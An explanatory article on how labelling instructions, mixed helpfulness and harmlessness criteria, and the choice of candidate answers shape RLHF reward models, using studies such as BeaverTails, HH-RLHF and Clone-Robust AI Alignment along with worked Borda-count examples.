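Instructions can also tell people whether to use their own standard or somebody else's. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 crowdworkers in the UK into three groups of 20, who each labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
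|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | Ignore what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines, and ignore your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ corrects for chance agreement on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. The agreement rate was 74%, but the κ values imply that labellers would have agreed on roughly two thirds of the posts by chance, because one answer was much more common than the other.

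Labellers who were told there was a standard and given a one-sentence definition of it agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions did. They also tended to disagree about the same posts. Detailed guidelines did produce a common standard, and Sparrow's specific rules did so to a lesser extent. A developer who adds a short definition of "harmless" to otherwise open instructions may therefore still be collecting personal opinions.

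The size of the effect depends on the posts. Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier labellers had split two to one, and put equal numbers of men and women in each group to encourage disagreement. They compared how much labellers agreed within each group, so their results don't show how often the guidelines reversed the majority's label. They also didn't train models on the labels.

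Higher agreement between labellers would change a reward model even if the majority still preferred the same answer in every comparison. If a share p of labellers prefers one answer, two randomly chosen labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 74% corresponds to an 85/15 split, which gives a score gap of about 1.7 under the Bradley–Terry model. At 94% agreement, the split is 97/3 and the gap is 3.4. If detailed guidelines had the same effect on a comparison between two chatbot answers, they would double the score gap even though the answers stayed the same.

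### The same two answers under different criteria

*BeaverTails*, a dataset from Peking University, contains two preference labels for each pair of chatbot answers. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer hostile prompts that people had written to provoke an AI system. Labellers first decided whether each answer was safe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

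These instructions treated helpfulness as separate from harm, so detailed, accurate directions for making methamphetamine counted as both helpful and extremely harmful. Another rule required that a safe answer always rank above an unsafe one, which settled many of the harmlessness labels in advance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favoured different answers in 53.8% of pairs. If labellers had chosen the more harmless answer by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 50%. The helpfulness label therefore barely predicts the harmlessness label, and the two differ slightly more often than they match.

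Some of these conflicts must come from noise. Ji, Liu and colleagues report that labellers using the same criterion agreed with one another 62.4% of the time on helpfulness and 60.9% on harmlessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers can also be inconsistent with themselves. Even so, changing the criterion reversed the label more often than changing the labeller, which reversed it in nearly 40% of comparisons. This comparison is rough because the agreement figures come from a larger release of the data than the one Li and colleagues used for training.

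The high rate of conflict is also partly due to the prompts. When someone asks how to steal from a shop, a helpful answer is usually harmful. But harmless answers to such prompts can still be helpful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a similar Anthropic dataset, ran an automatic classifier on the harmless answers in *BeaverTails* and classed only 19% of them as unhelpful.

Conflicts were much rarer in HelpSteer, where labellers rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Li and colleagues converted the ratings on each attribute into winners and losers. At least two attributes favoured different answers in 11.9% of pairs when three attributes were compared, and in only 17.9% when all five were, even though every extra attribute adds another chance of conflict. An answer that gets the facts right will usually be more helpful too, so telling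 labellers to judge correctness instead of helpfulness often won't change which answer they choose.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared helpfulness ratings with overall preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Labellers rated two answers separately on the same five attributes, then said which they preferred and how strongly. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, the combined labels still favoured one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the direct choice recorded distinctions that the five-point scale had missed. But the same people answered both questions in one task and may have tried to be consistent, so separate groups could well have differed more.

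The team also trained reward models on the ratings and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model picks the better of two answers. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, so the other four ratings evidently added little that this test could detect.

### Separate labels or one overall choice

A developer who cares about both helpfulness and harmlessness can ask labellers for a separate label on each, or for a single label that weighs the two. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same pairs of answers in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They used the separate labels to train one set of models and the single trade-off labels to train another, starting from three versions of Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each trained model beat the version it started from.

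| Starting model | Helpfulness, one trade-off label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, one trade-off label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

Separate labels gave better results every time, though only barely for Alpaca1's harmlessness. The difference was larger in the earlier *BeaverTails* experiment, which used GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained on separate labels beat Alpaca-7B 85.6% of the time on helpfulness and 82.6% on harmlessness, compared with 65.1% and 68.6% for a model trained on a combined ranking. Ji, Liu and colleagues think the combined instruction was ambiguous and made the labels inconsistent.

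They may be right, but the training method changed along with the labels in both projects. With separate labels, the researchers trained a second model to score harm and used an algorithm that raised helpfulness while penalising harm. With a single label, they used a more standard form of RLHF, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing the question labellers were asked. The *PKU-SafeRLHF* data has all three labels for the same answers, so it could show how often the trade-off label matches the helpfulness label when the helpfulness and harm labels disagree.

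### A criterion for each comparison

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further by attaching a written criterion to every comparison. The reward model takes the prompt x, the answer y and the criterion c as input, so its score has the form r(x, y, c).

To test such models, three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria and labelled comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. The team discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725. So the students sometimes disagreed even when they applied the same criterion to the same comparison, although they had written the criteria themselves. Removing those cases makes the benchmark cleaner, but also makes written criteria seem to settle more comparisons than they did.

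The training data came from existing pairs of answers. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a user preference that favoured one answer, and three other language models checked that the label matched the preference. The resulting reward model picked the right answer 73.7% of the time when there were no ties, and 65.4% when a tie was a possible answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model tested, scored 66.5% on the version with ties. Telling these models which criterion to use didn't ensure that they would apply it as people did. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

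### Reward models on each other's test sets

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic reward models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A model that had learned nothing relevant to the new comparisons would be right about half the time, so a model well below 50% must have learned something that predicts the other labels in reverse. Willingness to comply is a plausible candidate, since labellers will tend to like it in answers to ordinary requests and dislike it in answers to hostile ones.

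*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a milder result from Meta, which trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model matched 63.2% of the labels on Meta's helpfulness test set and 62.8% on its safety test set. The safety model matched 64.5% of the safety labels but only 56.2% of the helpfulness labels. Meta mixed some safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data and some helpfulness comparisons into the safety model's, which probably reduced the gaps.

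In both projects, the prompts and candidate answers changed along with the instructions, so the cross-tests measure the combined effect of all three. Even if Anthropic's labellers had used one rubric throughout, a reward model trained on requests for recipes and travel advice might do badly on requests for weapons, because it would have seen few refusals and few cases where a refusal was the better answer.

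*BeaverTails* helps to separate the effect of the criterion from that of the prompts and answers, because its helpfulness and harmlessness labels apply to the same answers to the same prompts. The two labels conflict slightly more than half the time, so a reward model that predicted helpfulness perfectly would score about 46% on harmlessness. Changing the criterion alone is therefore enough to push accuracy slightly below chance on hostile prompts. Anthropic's larger reversal may also be partly due to its prompts and answers.

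### Changing the wording but not the goal

Small changes in wording can substantially alter people's survey answers, as Coyne notes in his discussion of labelling instructions. *AIR* (2025) reports a direct experiment on preference data, but with an AI judge instead of human labellers. The judge scored answers one at a time or compared them in pairs, with or without extra guidance and explanations. The researchers then trained the same language model on each set of labels with DPO.

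Before this training, the model averaged 34.0 across five benchmarks. Afterwards, it averaged between 40.7 and 42.7, depending on the judge's instructions. Scoring answers one at a time with basic instructions gave the highest average, and comparing them in pairs with an explanation gave the lowest. The instructions therefore changed the average by about 2 points, while training on any of these sets of labels raised it by at least 6.7.

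These variants all seem to describe much the same idea of a good answer, so the small differences don't suggest that switching from helpfulness to harmlessness would matter little. Benchmark averages can also stay level while many individual labels change. An AI judge may react to wording differently from a person, who might get tired, skim the guidance or fill gaps from personal experience.

### When one answer is better on every criterion

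Changing the instructions affects labels least when one answer is better on every criterion the labeller might apply. If someone asks whether antibiotics help with a cold, a kind and accurate answer beats a curt and false one under almost any rubric. Ranking kindness above accuracy, or the reverse, doesn't change the label because the same answer is better on both.

Such pairs are common in some datasets. In HelpSteer, all five attributes were compatible with the same winner in about 82% of pairs. In the forum experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, more than 96% of comments showed no significant difference between the two sets of instructions. However, with only 20 labellers per set, the test could detect only fairly large differences.

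Developers can also create pairs like this deliberately. Where helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different answers, Li and colleagues had language models write a third answer meant to beat both on both criteria. A shoplifter's question, for example, might get a refusal that also explains where to find free food. Li and colleagues then trained on comparisons between the new answers and the old ones. On the *BeaverTails* prompts, this raised average helpfulness and harmlessness scores by 2.1 and 3.0 points over other methods.

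When Li and colleagues reduced the share of conflicting pairs in the training data, performance generally improved, but developers were less able to shift the finished model between the two goals. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that discarding every conflict loses useful information, though their labels came from scoring models instead of people.

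If every kind answer in a dataset is also accurate, labellers would produce the same labels whether their rubric put accuracy or kindness first. A reward model trained on those labels could score very well on similar pairs, but it would not have learned from them whether to prefer the short, accurate answer to the antibiotics question or the kinder one with the false claim.

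## What does one score mean when several criteria are mixed?

Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as a single dataset, usually called HH-RLHF. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) counts more than 500 public reward models trained on it. A model trained on the pooled comparisons isn't given the criterion behind each label or how each labeller weighed the parts of a rubric. It still has to give each answer one score, so the fitting procedure settles conflicts between labels by a rule that perhaps nobody chose.

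### Three answers to one request

Suppose a user asks how to clear a wasps' nest with petrol. Full compliance (F) explains how to do it, and scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A safe partial answer (S) explains how to use a wasp spray instead and when to call pest control, and scores 0.9 for both. A refusal (R) scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness.

Now suppose labellers judge 60% of comparisons on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness. They always choose the answer with the higher value on the criterion they are using, and each pair of answers is compared equally often. F beats S and S beats R on helpfulness, and the order is reversed on harmlessness. F therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while S wins 40% against F and 60% against R.

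| Answer | Average utility, 60% helpfulness | Average wins, 60% helpfulness | Average utility, 40% helpfulness | Average wins, 40% helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 60% | 0.4 | 40% |
| S | 0.9 | 50% | 0.9 | 50% |
| R | 0.4 | 40% | 0.6 | 60% |

Average utility here means an answer's value on the two criteria, weighted by each criterion's share of the data. S has the highest average utility in both cases, and would have it under any weighting that gives each criterion more than 10%. But F wins most often when most labels are for helpfulness, and R wins most often when most are for harmlessness. S wins exactly half its comparisons at every mix, so it never comes first on its own. On each criterion, it loses narrowly to the best answer and beats the worst by a wide margin, but each result counts as one comparison regardless of the margin.

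A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 60/40 data scores F about 0.27 above S and S about 0.27 above R. Training can magnify these small differences. If the reference model writes the three answers equally often and the KL penalty has strength 0.1, the best policy complies fully about 93% of the time. With the shares reversed, it refuses about 93% of the time. Even if the developer collected more helpfulness labels only because they were cheaper, the resulting chatbot will usually explain how to use the petrol.

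### Why the scores follow average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context affects the labels, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

The proof assumes a finite set of answers and unlimited comparisons, with every pair compared equally often. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the order of the answers can change. The mix of hidden contexts must also be the same for every pair. The fitting procedure must be able to give each answer any score, and must find the exact minimum of the loss, which includes a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The labellers don't have to choose in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

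At the minimum, a slight change to any one score can't reduce the loss. For each answer a, this gives the condition:

λ r(a) + Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a beats c)

Both sums run over all the other answers c, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is tiny, the condition means that the model's predicted wins for an answer add up to its actual wins.

Suppose F has more actual wins than S, but its score is the same or lower. The formula then predicts that F beats any third answer no more often than S does, and that F beats S at most half the time. F's predicted wins and penalty term would therefore be no higher than S's. This would make the left-hand side no larger for F than for S, which is impossible because the right-hand side is larger for F. The answer with more wins must therefore have the higher score.

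Borda count can also rank an option first when a majority prefers another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting theory in machine learning, lists this failure among the problems that RLHF inherits. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for everyone else. Option B has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and option C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Yet B comes first on Borda count because it beats C 90% of the time, which raises its average win rate to 65%, compared with 60% for A.

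### When choices carry strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that average wins and average utility rank answers in the same order if hidden context acts like ordinary random noise, raising or lowering each answer's value independently and with the same distribution. Their result also needs a mild condition that rules out odd distributions. The wasps example breaks the assumption about noise. S has the same value under both criteria, while F's value switches between 1 and 0 and R's always moves the opposite way.

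Collecting more labels wouldn't solve the problem in general. Suppose half the labellers prefer answer A and half prefer answer B. If those who prefer B care a great deal and the others care only slightly, B has the higher average utility. If the strengths are reversed, A does. The labels are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these comparisons can determine which answer is better on average.

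Noisier choices do preserve some of the missing information, because people make more mistakes when two answers are close. The rate at which they choose the better answer therefore depends on how much better it is. Suppose a labeller's chance of choosing an answer is σ(k × the difference in value), with k = 10. Labellers judging helpfulness now choose F over S only 73% of the time, but still choose F over R almost every time. With the original 60/40 mix, average win rates become 52% for F, 63% for S and 35% for R, so S comes first. F regains the lead once labellers judging helpfulness choose it over S more than about 87.5% of the time, so more careful labellers would produce a worse ranking in this example.

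*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a general guarantee for this kind of noise. If values lie between 0 and 1, the best available average utility is at most

(k/2 × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)))²

times the average utility of the Borda winner. At k = 1 this is about 1.17, so the winner has at least 85% of the best possible value. At k = 10 the factor is 25, which guarantees very little, and it grows without limit as choices become more consistent. Noise helps only if it depends on the size of the difference. If labellers pressed the wrong button in 10% of all comparisons, every win rate would move towards one half and the order would stay the same.

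### Labellers who want different things

The same mathematics applies when the hidden context is who is making the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes, most comparisons will favour answers that don't mention the grant. Those answers are slightly shorter for the wealthier users to read, but the other users may not learn how to pay for college.

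Ranking by average utility would put the grant information first, because it accounts for how much the minority cares. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous, and Borda count gives extreme values less weight.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the harmlessness labellers in the wasps example can't get a refusal, but want to prevent full compliance. They can claim to prefer S to R, although they prefer R. S then comes first, winning 70% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for F. In this case the lie makes the answer with the highest average utility win, but other lies could make it lose. Paid labellers may have little motive to lie, since they rarely know what everyone else is choosing, but an organised group of volunteers might have more.

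### When the prompt reveals the criterion

In real data, the prompt often shows which criterion applied. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that each subset of HH-RLHF has its own criterion. Each subset also has its own kind of prompt, so a reward model can learn to apply a different criterion to each kind. In that case, the overall 60/40 split matters much less than the split among similar prompts.

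Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this when they tried to test their theory. Their first models, trained on the original labels, judged harmful prompts by harmlessness and innocent ones by helpfulness. To hide the criterion from the models, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human labeller, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

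They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7% of cases, but was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases and picked the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time. So mixing criteria can make a reward model score jailbroken answers above safe ones, at least when nothing in the prompt shows which criterion applies.

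Tanwar and Anastasova trained 54 small reward models on the original labels in HH-RLHF. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both, with three runs for each combination. On the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, the helpfulness models chose the better answer 87% of the time, the mixed models 88% and the harmlessness models 18%. Adding harmlessness labels therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these pairs, as we'd expect if the models could recognise an ordinary request.

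The mixed models did worse on pairs with dangerous requests. The harmlessness models preferred a refusal in 96% of these pairs. Of the dangerous-request pairs that at least one single-criterion model ranked correctly, the mixed models also ranked 43% correctly, a share that Tanwar and Atanasova call "retention". This implies that the mixed models preferred the refusal less than half the time. Perhaps such small models couldn't reliably tell when the harmlessness criterion applied, or the test prompts differed too much from the training ones.

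Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. These figures look worse than they are, because the two single-criterion models have two chances to get each pair right. If all the models guessed at random, retention would be 0.5. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero, as we'd expect if conflicting labels partly cancel out.

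### What fitted models have absorbed

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tried to measure what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF. They compared two public OpenAssistant models, each with 435 million parameters. One was trained on three datasets covering web questions, summaries and instructions, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo tagged both answers in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features, including whether they were helpful, harmless, eloquent or a refusal. Revel and colleagues then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the other features stayed the same. They call this the feature's imprint. The model trained on HH-RLHF gave scores from −8.5 to 6.2.

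| Feature of the answer | Points before HH-RLHF | Points after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive in tone | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| A refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Training on HH-RLHF evidently taught the model to reward harmlessness, which was then worth about twice as many points as helpfulness, although no rubric had set that ratio for labellers. The model also gave slightly lower scores to answers tagged as honest, even though the helpfulness instructions asked for honesty. That might mean little, since GPT-4 Turbo tagged about 95% of all answers as honest and often lacked the information to check whether a claim was true.

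According to these figures, an answer that is both helpful and harmless gains 3.17 points, a harmless but unhelpful refusal gains 2.70, and a helpful but harmful answer gains 1.08. This would put S first in the wasps example. But a regression that adds up points always favours an answer with both good features if each has a positive value, so it can't show how the model handles a conflict between them.

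In 74% of pairs, the model trained on HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the answer labellers had preferred, up from 57% for the earlier model. It favoured the rejected answer in the other 26%, even though these pairs came from its training data. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the labeller and the later one didn't. Some of these labels were probably noise. GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness tags didn't favour either answer in 73% of pairs, and Revel and colleagues found the answers in many pairs hard to tell apart when they compared them by hand.

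They also had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs without changing the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labellers fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made a preferred answer less positive in tone, the odds of the reward model switching to the rejected answer rose by about 13%. But when two other language models repeated the tagging on a sample, they mostly agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness and hardly at all about tone or eloquence. The imprint of harmlessness is therefore much better supported than the imprints of style.

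### Do named scores measure what their names suggest?

Some reward models give separate scores that developers can inspect directly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives one for each of the five qualities that HelpSteer's labellers rated. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which gives 19. Its developers added a layer with one output per score to an existing reward model and trained that layer on ratings of separate qualities. A second network uses the prompt to set each score's weight in the final score.

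A small audit, posted online without peer review, tested whether ArmoRM's heads predict human choices. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness head scored the preferred answer higher only 43% of the time, and the verbosity head did so 39% of the time. The audit then tested the heads on pairs built from HelpSteer2 that differed mainly in one rated quality. The helpfulness head ranked 67% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, and the verbosity head ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly. A head can therefore track its named quality quite well and still fail to predict which answer people choose overall.

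The audit has serious weaknesses. The author used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample, and didn't record which criterion each label followed. If most were harmlessness labels, a good helpfulness head could easily score below 50%. The audit reports results for heads called "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", but *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, the model's public page, lists no heads with those names, so some of the results may belong to different heads. The page does list the helpfulness and verbosity heads, as qualities from HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 is the successor to HelpSteer, so good results on it aren't a very independent test.

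### Separate scores, distributions and explicit weights

The most direct remedy is to train a separate reward model for each criterion, as Meta did for Llama 2. This requires a record of which criterion each label was based on. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this record may not exist, for instance when labellers unknowingly interpret the same instructions differently.

The developer then has to combine the scores, and separate models don't supply information that was missing from the comparisons. In the noise-free wasps example, a helpfulness model would space F, S and R evenly, and a harmlessness model would space them evenly in the reverse order. Weighting helpfulness at 60% and harmlessness at 40% would put F first again, and equal weights would produce a three-way tie. The developer can now choose the weights, but neither model has learned that S is almost as helpful as F.

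Numerical ratings can supply this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on utility values recovers the average utility even when the context is hidden. However, labellers must use the scale consistently, and someone must decide whether a point of helpfulness is worth a point of harmlessness.

A developer can also give the reward model the criterion as an input. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* tests this design, and one with a separate output for each criterion, on prompts labeled by a criterion not usually applied to that kind of prompt. These prompts are difficult because if all the harmlessness labels are on hostile prompts, for example, the training data doesn't show which of two answers to an innocent prompt is more harmless. A developer would need to collect a label for each criterion on at least some of the same pairs, as *BeaverTails*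 does, and pay for the extra work.

When nobody recorded the criterion, a reward model can at least estimate how much an answer's value varies. In the method Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, the model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities for ten score levels. They calculated the proportion of the variation in scores that came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the pooled data. The lower proportion for the pooled data revealed the mixture, even though the model had no information about which label followed which criterion.

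The researchers then ranked answers by a pessimistic score near the bottom of each distribution, which penalized answers with widely varying values. In the ten-level version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of jailbreaks and had 68.2% accuracy on helpfulness, so the pessimistic ranking was safer but about two points less accurate. But a distribution doesn't show why labels conflict. The same pessimistic score could penalize the Pell Grant information, because users disagree about that too.

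Finally, a developer can set the weights openly. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains a language model with a chosen weight on each goal and shows its replies to a request for sexually explicit writing. With a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness, the model refused. At 0.5, it refused the explicit version but offered a milder romantic scene. This is one illustrative example, and a weight of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the two goals matter equally, because the effect of a weight also depends on the scale of each score. Still, users and critics can see the weights and argue about them, which they can't do when the balance depends on how many labels of each kind a developer happened to collect.

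## How does the choice of candidate answers change the score?

A developer can keep the same rubric and labellers and still get a different reward model by changing which answers the labellers compare. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the proportions of those answers can matter too. In their setting, a language model answers each prompt twice, a random labeller chooses between the two answers, and the developer has unlimited labels. If giving each answer a single score can't reproduce how often labellers prefer each answer to each other answer, the best-fitting scores depend on how often the language model writes each one. Two language models that write the same answers in different proportions can therefore produce reward models that disagree.

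A reward model scores one answer at a time, but it learns to do so from comparisons between answers, so an answer's score depends partly on which others it was compared with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining an answer's Borda score as the chance that labellers prefer it to a random answer from the distribution that supplied the candidates. A tennis player's share of matches won has the same weakness, since it rises when she plays more beginners.

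### Three answers about antibiotics

Suppose labellers compare three answers to the question about antibiotics and colds. A is plain and correct, B is polished but contains an error, and C is correct but curt. They prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but split evenly between A and C. Perhaps many of them see no real difference between two correct answers, while B's polish stands out next to C.

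If every pair is compared equally often, A's win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, B's to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and C's to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first because B beats C more often than A does, even though A beats B in most of their direct comparisons.

To find out when the order changes, count A against B as one comparison, and let w be the relative frequency of each pairing with C. As in the derivation of the Borda result, the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. Write a, b and c for the three scores and ignore the tiny penalty. The conditions for A and B are then:

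σ(a − b) + w σ(a − c) = 0.6 + 0.5w

σ(b − a) + w σ(b − c) = 0.4 + 0.9w

If a and b are equal, the left-hand sides are equal, so the right-hand sides must be too, which happens only when w = 0.5. If w is smaller, A has more actual wins than B and, by the same argument as in the Borda proof, a higher score. So A scores above B if each pairing with C appears less than half as often as the pairing of A with B, and below B if it appears more than half as often.

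The table shows the fitted scores for several mixes. The last column assumes a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a reference model that produces A and B equally often.

| Frequency of each pairing with C, relative to A against B | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that A beats B | A's share of the best policy's A and B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.28 | 43% | 6% |
| Half | 0 | 50% | 50% |
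| A quarter | 0.18 | 55% | 86% |
| C never appears | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| A and B never meet | −2.20 | 10% | Almost 0% |

The labellers' real preference for A over B is 60% in every row. Only the mix of comparisons changes, yet the trained chatbot goes from nearly always giving the polished answer with the error to nearly always giving the plain, correct one.

In the setting that Munos and colleagues studied, the mix of pairs depends on how often the policy writes each answer. The fitted scores must make each answer's predicted win rate against a random answer from the policy equal its actual one. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the policy's shares of the three answers, and an answer compared with a copy of itself counts as half a win, A's actual win rate exceeds B's by 0.1(p_A + p_B) − 0.4p_C. B therefore scores higher than A if the policy writes C, the curt answer, more than a fifth of the time,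 and lower if it writes C less often.

### When the proportions don't matter

With equal proportions, the fitted model underestimates A's chance against B by 17 percentage points and overestimates its chance against C by the same amount. The two errors cancel in A's total, which is the only condition the fit has to meet. If B becomes more common, the errors no longer cancel and the scores must change. Munos and colleagues use this idea in their proof by taking a pair that the model predicts wrongly and making one of its answers more common, so that the old scores no longer meet the fitting condition.

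If labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, there are no such errors. One set of scores gives the right win rate for every pair, so it minimises the loss whatever the mix of pairs. With unlimited labels, training will recover the same score differences from any mix, as long as chains of comparisons link all the answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of statistical work on how fitting recovers the true scores when the data follow the model.

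The antibiotics labels are far from meeting this condition. A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 9 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these odds multiply, so A should beat C at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but the labellers split evenly between the two. Real labels can depart from the model simply because labellers have different tastes. Even if each labeller follows the formula, their combined labels usually won't.

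### Near-duplicate answers

A language model that answers the same prompt many times will often write nearly the same thing, and each repetition gives that kind of answer more weight in the comparisons. Voting theorists call duplicate candidates "clones". Since the 1980s, they have considered it desirable that adding a clone doesn't change who wins, but under the Borda count it can.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a copy of one answer can change how standard reward fitting ranks the others. In their example, 40% of labellers rank three answers in the order a, b, c, 30% in the order c, a, b, and 30% in the order b, c, a. Each labeller chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Answer a ranks first because its win rates against the other two answers total 1.09, compared with 1.00 for b and 0.91 for c. If the developer adds an exact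 copy of c, b's total rises to 1.64 and a's to only 1.54, so b ranks first. Answer b gains more because it usually beats c, while a usually loses to c.

Adding copies of an answer can also lower its rank. In the antibiotics example, suppose the developer adds three near-copies of the polished answer and still compares every pair equally often. A now beats each of four polished answers 60% of the time, which brings its total to 2.9. Each polished answer totals 2.8 because it wins only half of its comparisons with its own copies. A therefore moves ahead, even though no one's preferences have changed.

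To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space and measure how much of the space is closer to each answer than to any other. A near-copy's weight comes mostly from the answer it resembles, so the other weights barely change. They proved that this keeps the learned scores stable, provided labellers value similar answers similarly.

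The researchers also ran this test on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write descriptions that stressed food, art or romance, and to simulate three types of labeller who cared about these topics to different degrees. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average score before the researchers added near-duplicates, and art the highest afterwards. The averages from the weighted method stayed roughly the same.

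This shows that the problem can occur with ordinary text, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the topics and simulated the labellers, and they note that real answers to such a prompt may be more balanced. Their proof also assumes many comparisons for every pair, while real datasets usually have one comparison per answer. It is also hard to decide which answers are similar. "Antibiotics help with a cold" and "Antibiotics don't help with a cold" share nearly all their words. If the chosen measure rates them as similar, the method will treat them as near-copies even though one is false.

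### Differences that labellers never saw

In the last row of the table, labellers compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. The reward model fits every recorded win rate exactly, yet predicts that A beats B 10% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The developer couldn't find this mistake by checking the model against more labels of the same kind. If labellers also never compared C with anything, the labels would contain no information about how the three answers rank.

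Neural reward models fill such gaps by generalising from features of the text, which may not work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the labels may teach a preference for certain formats or for refusing, but not subtle truthfulness. For example, if every rejected answer about colds is rude and garbled, a reward model can predict all the labels by detecting rudeness.

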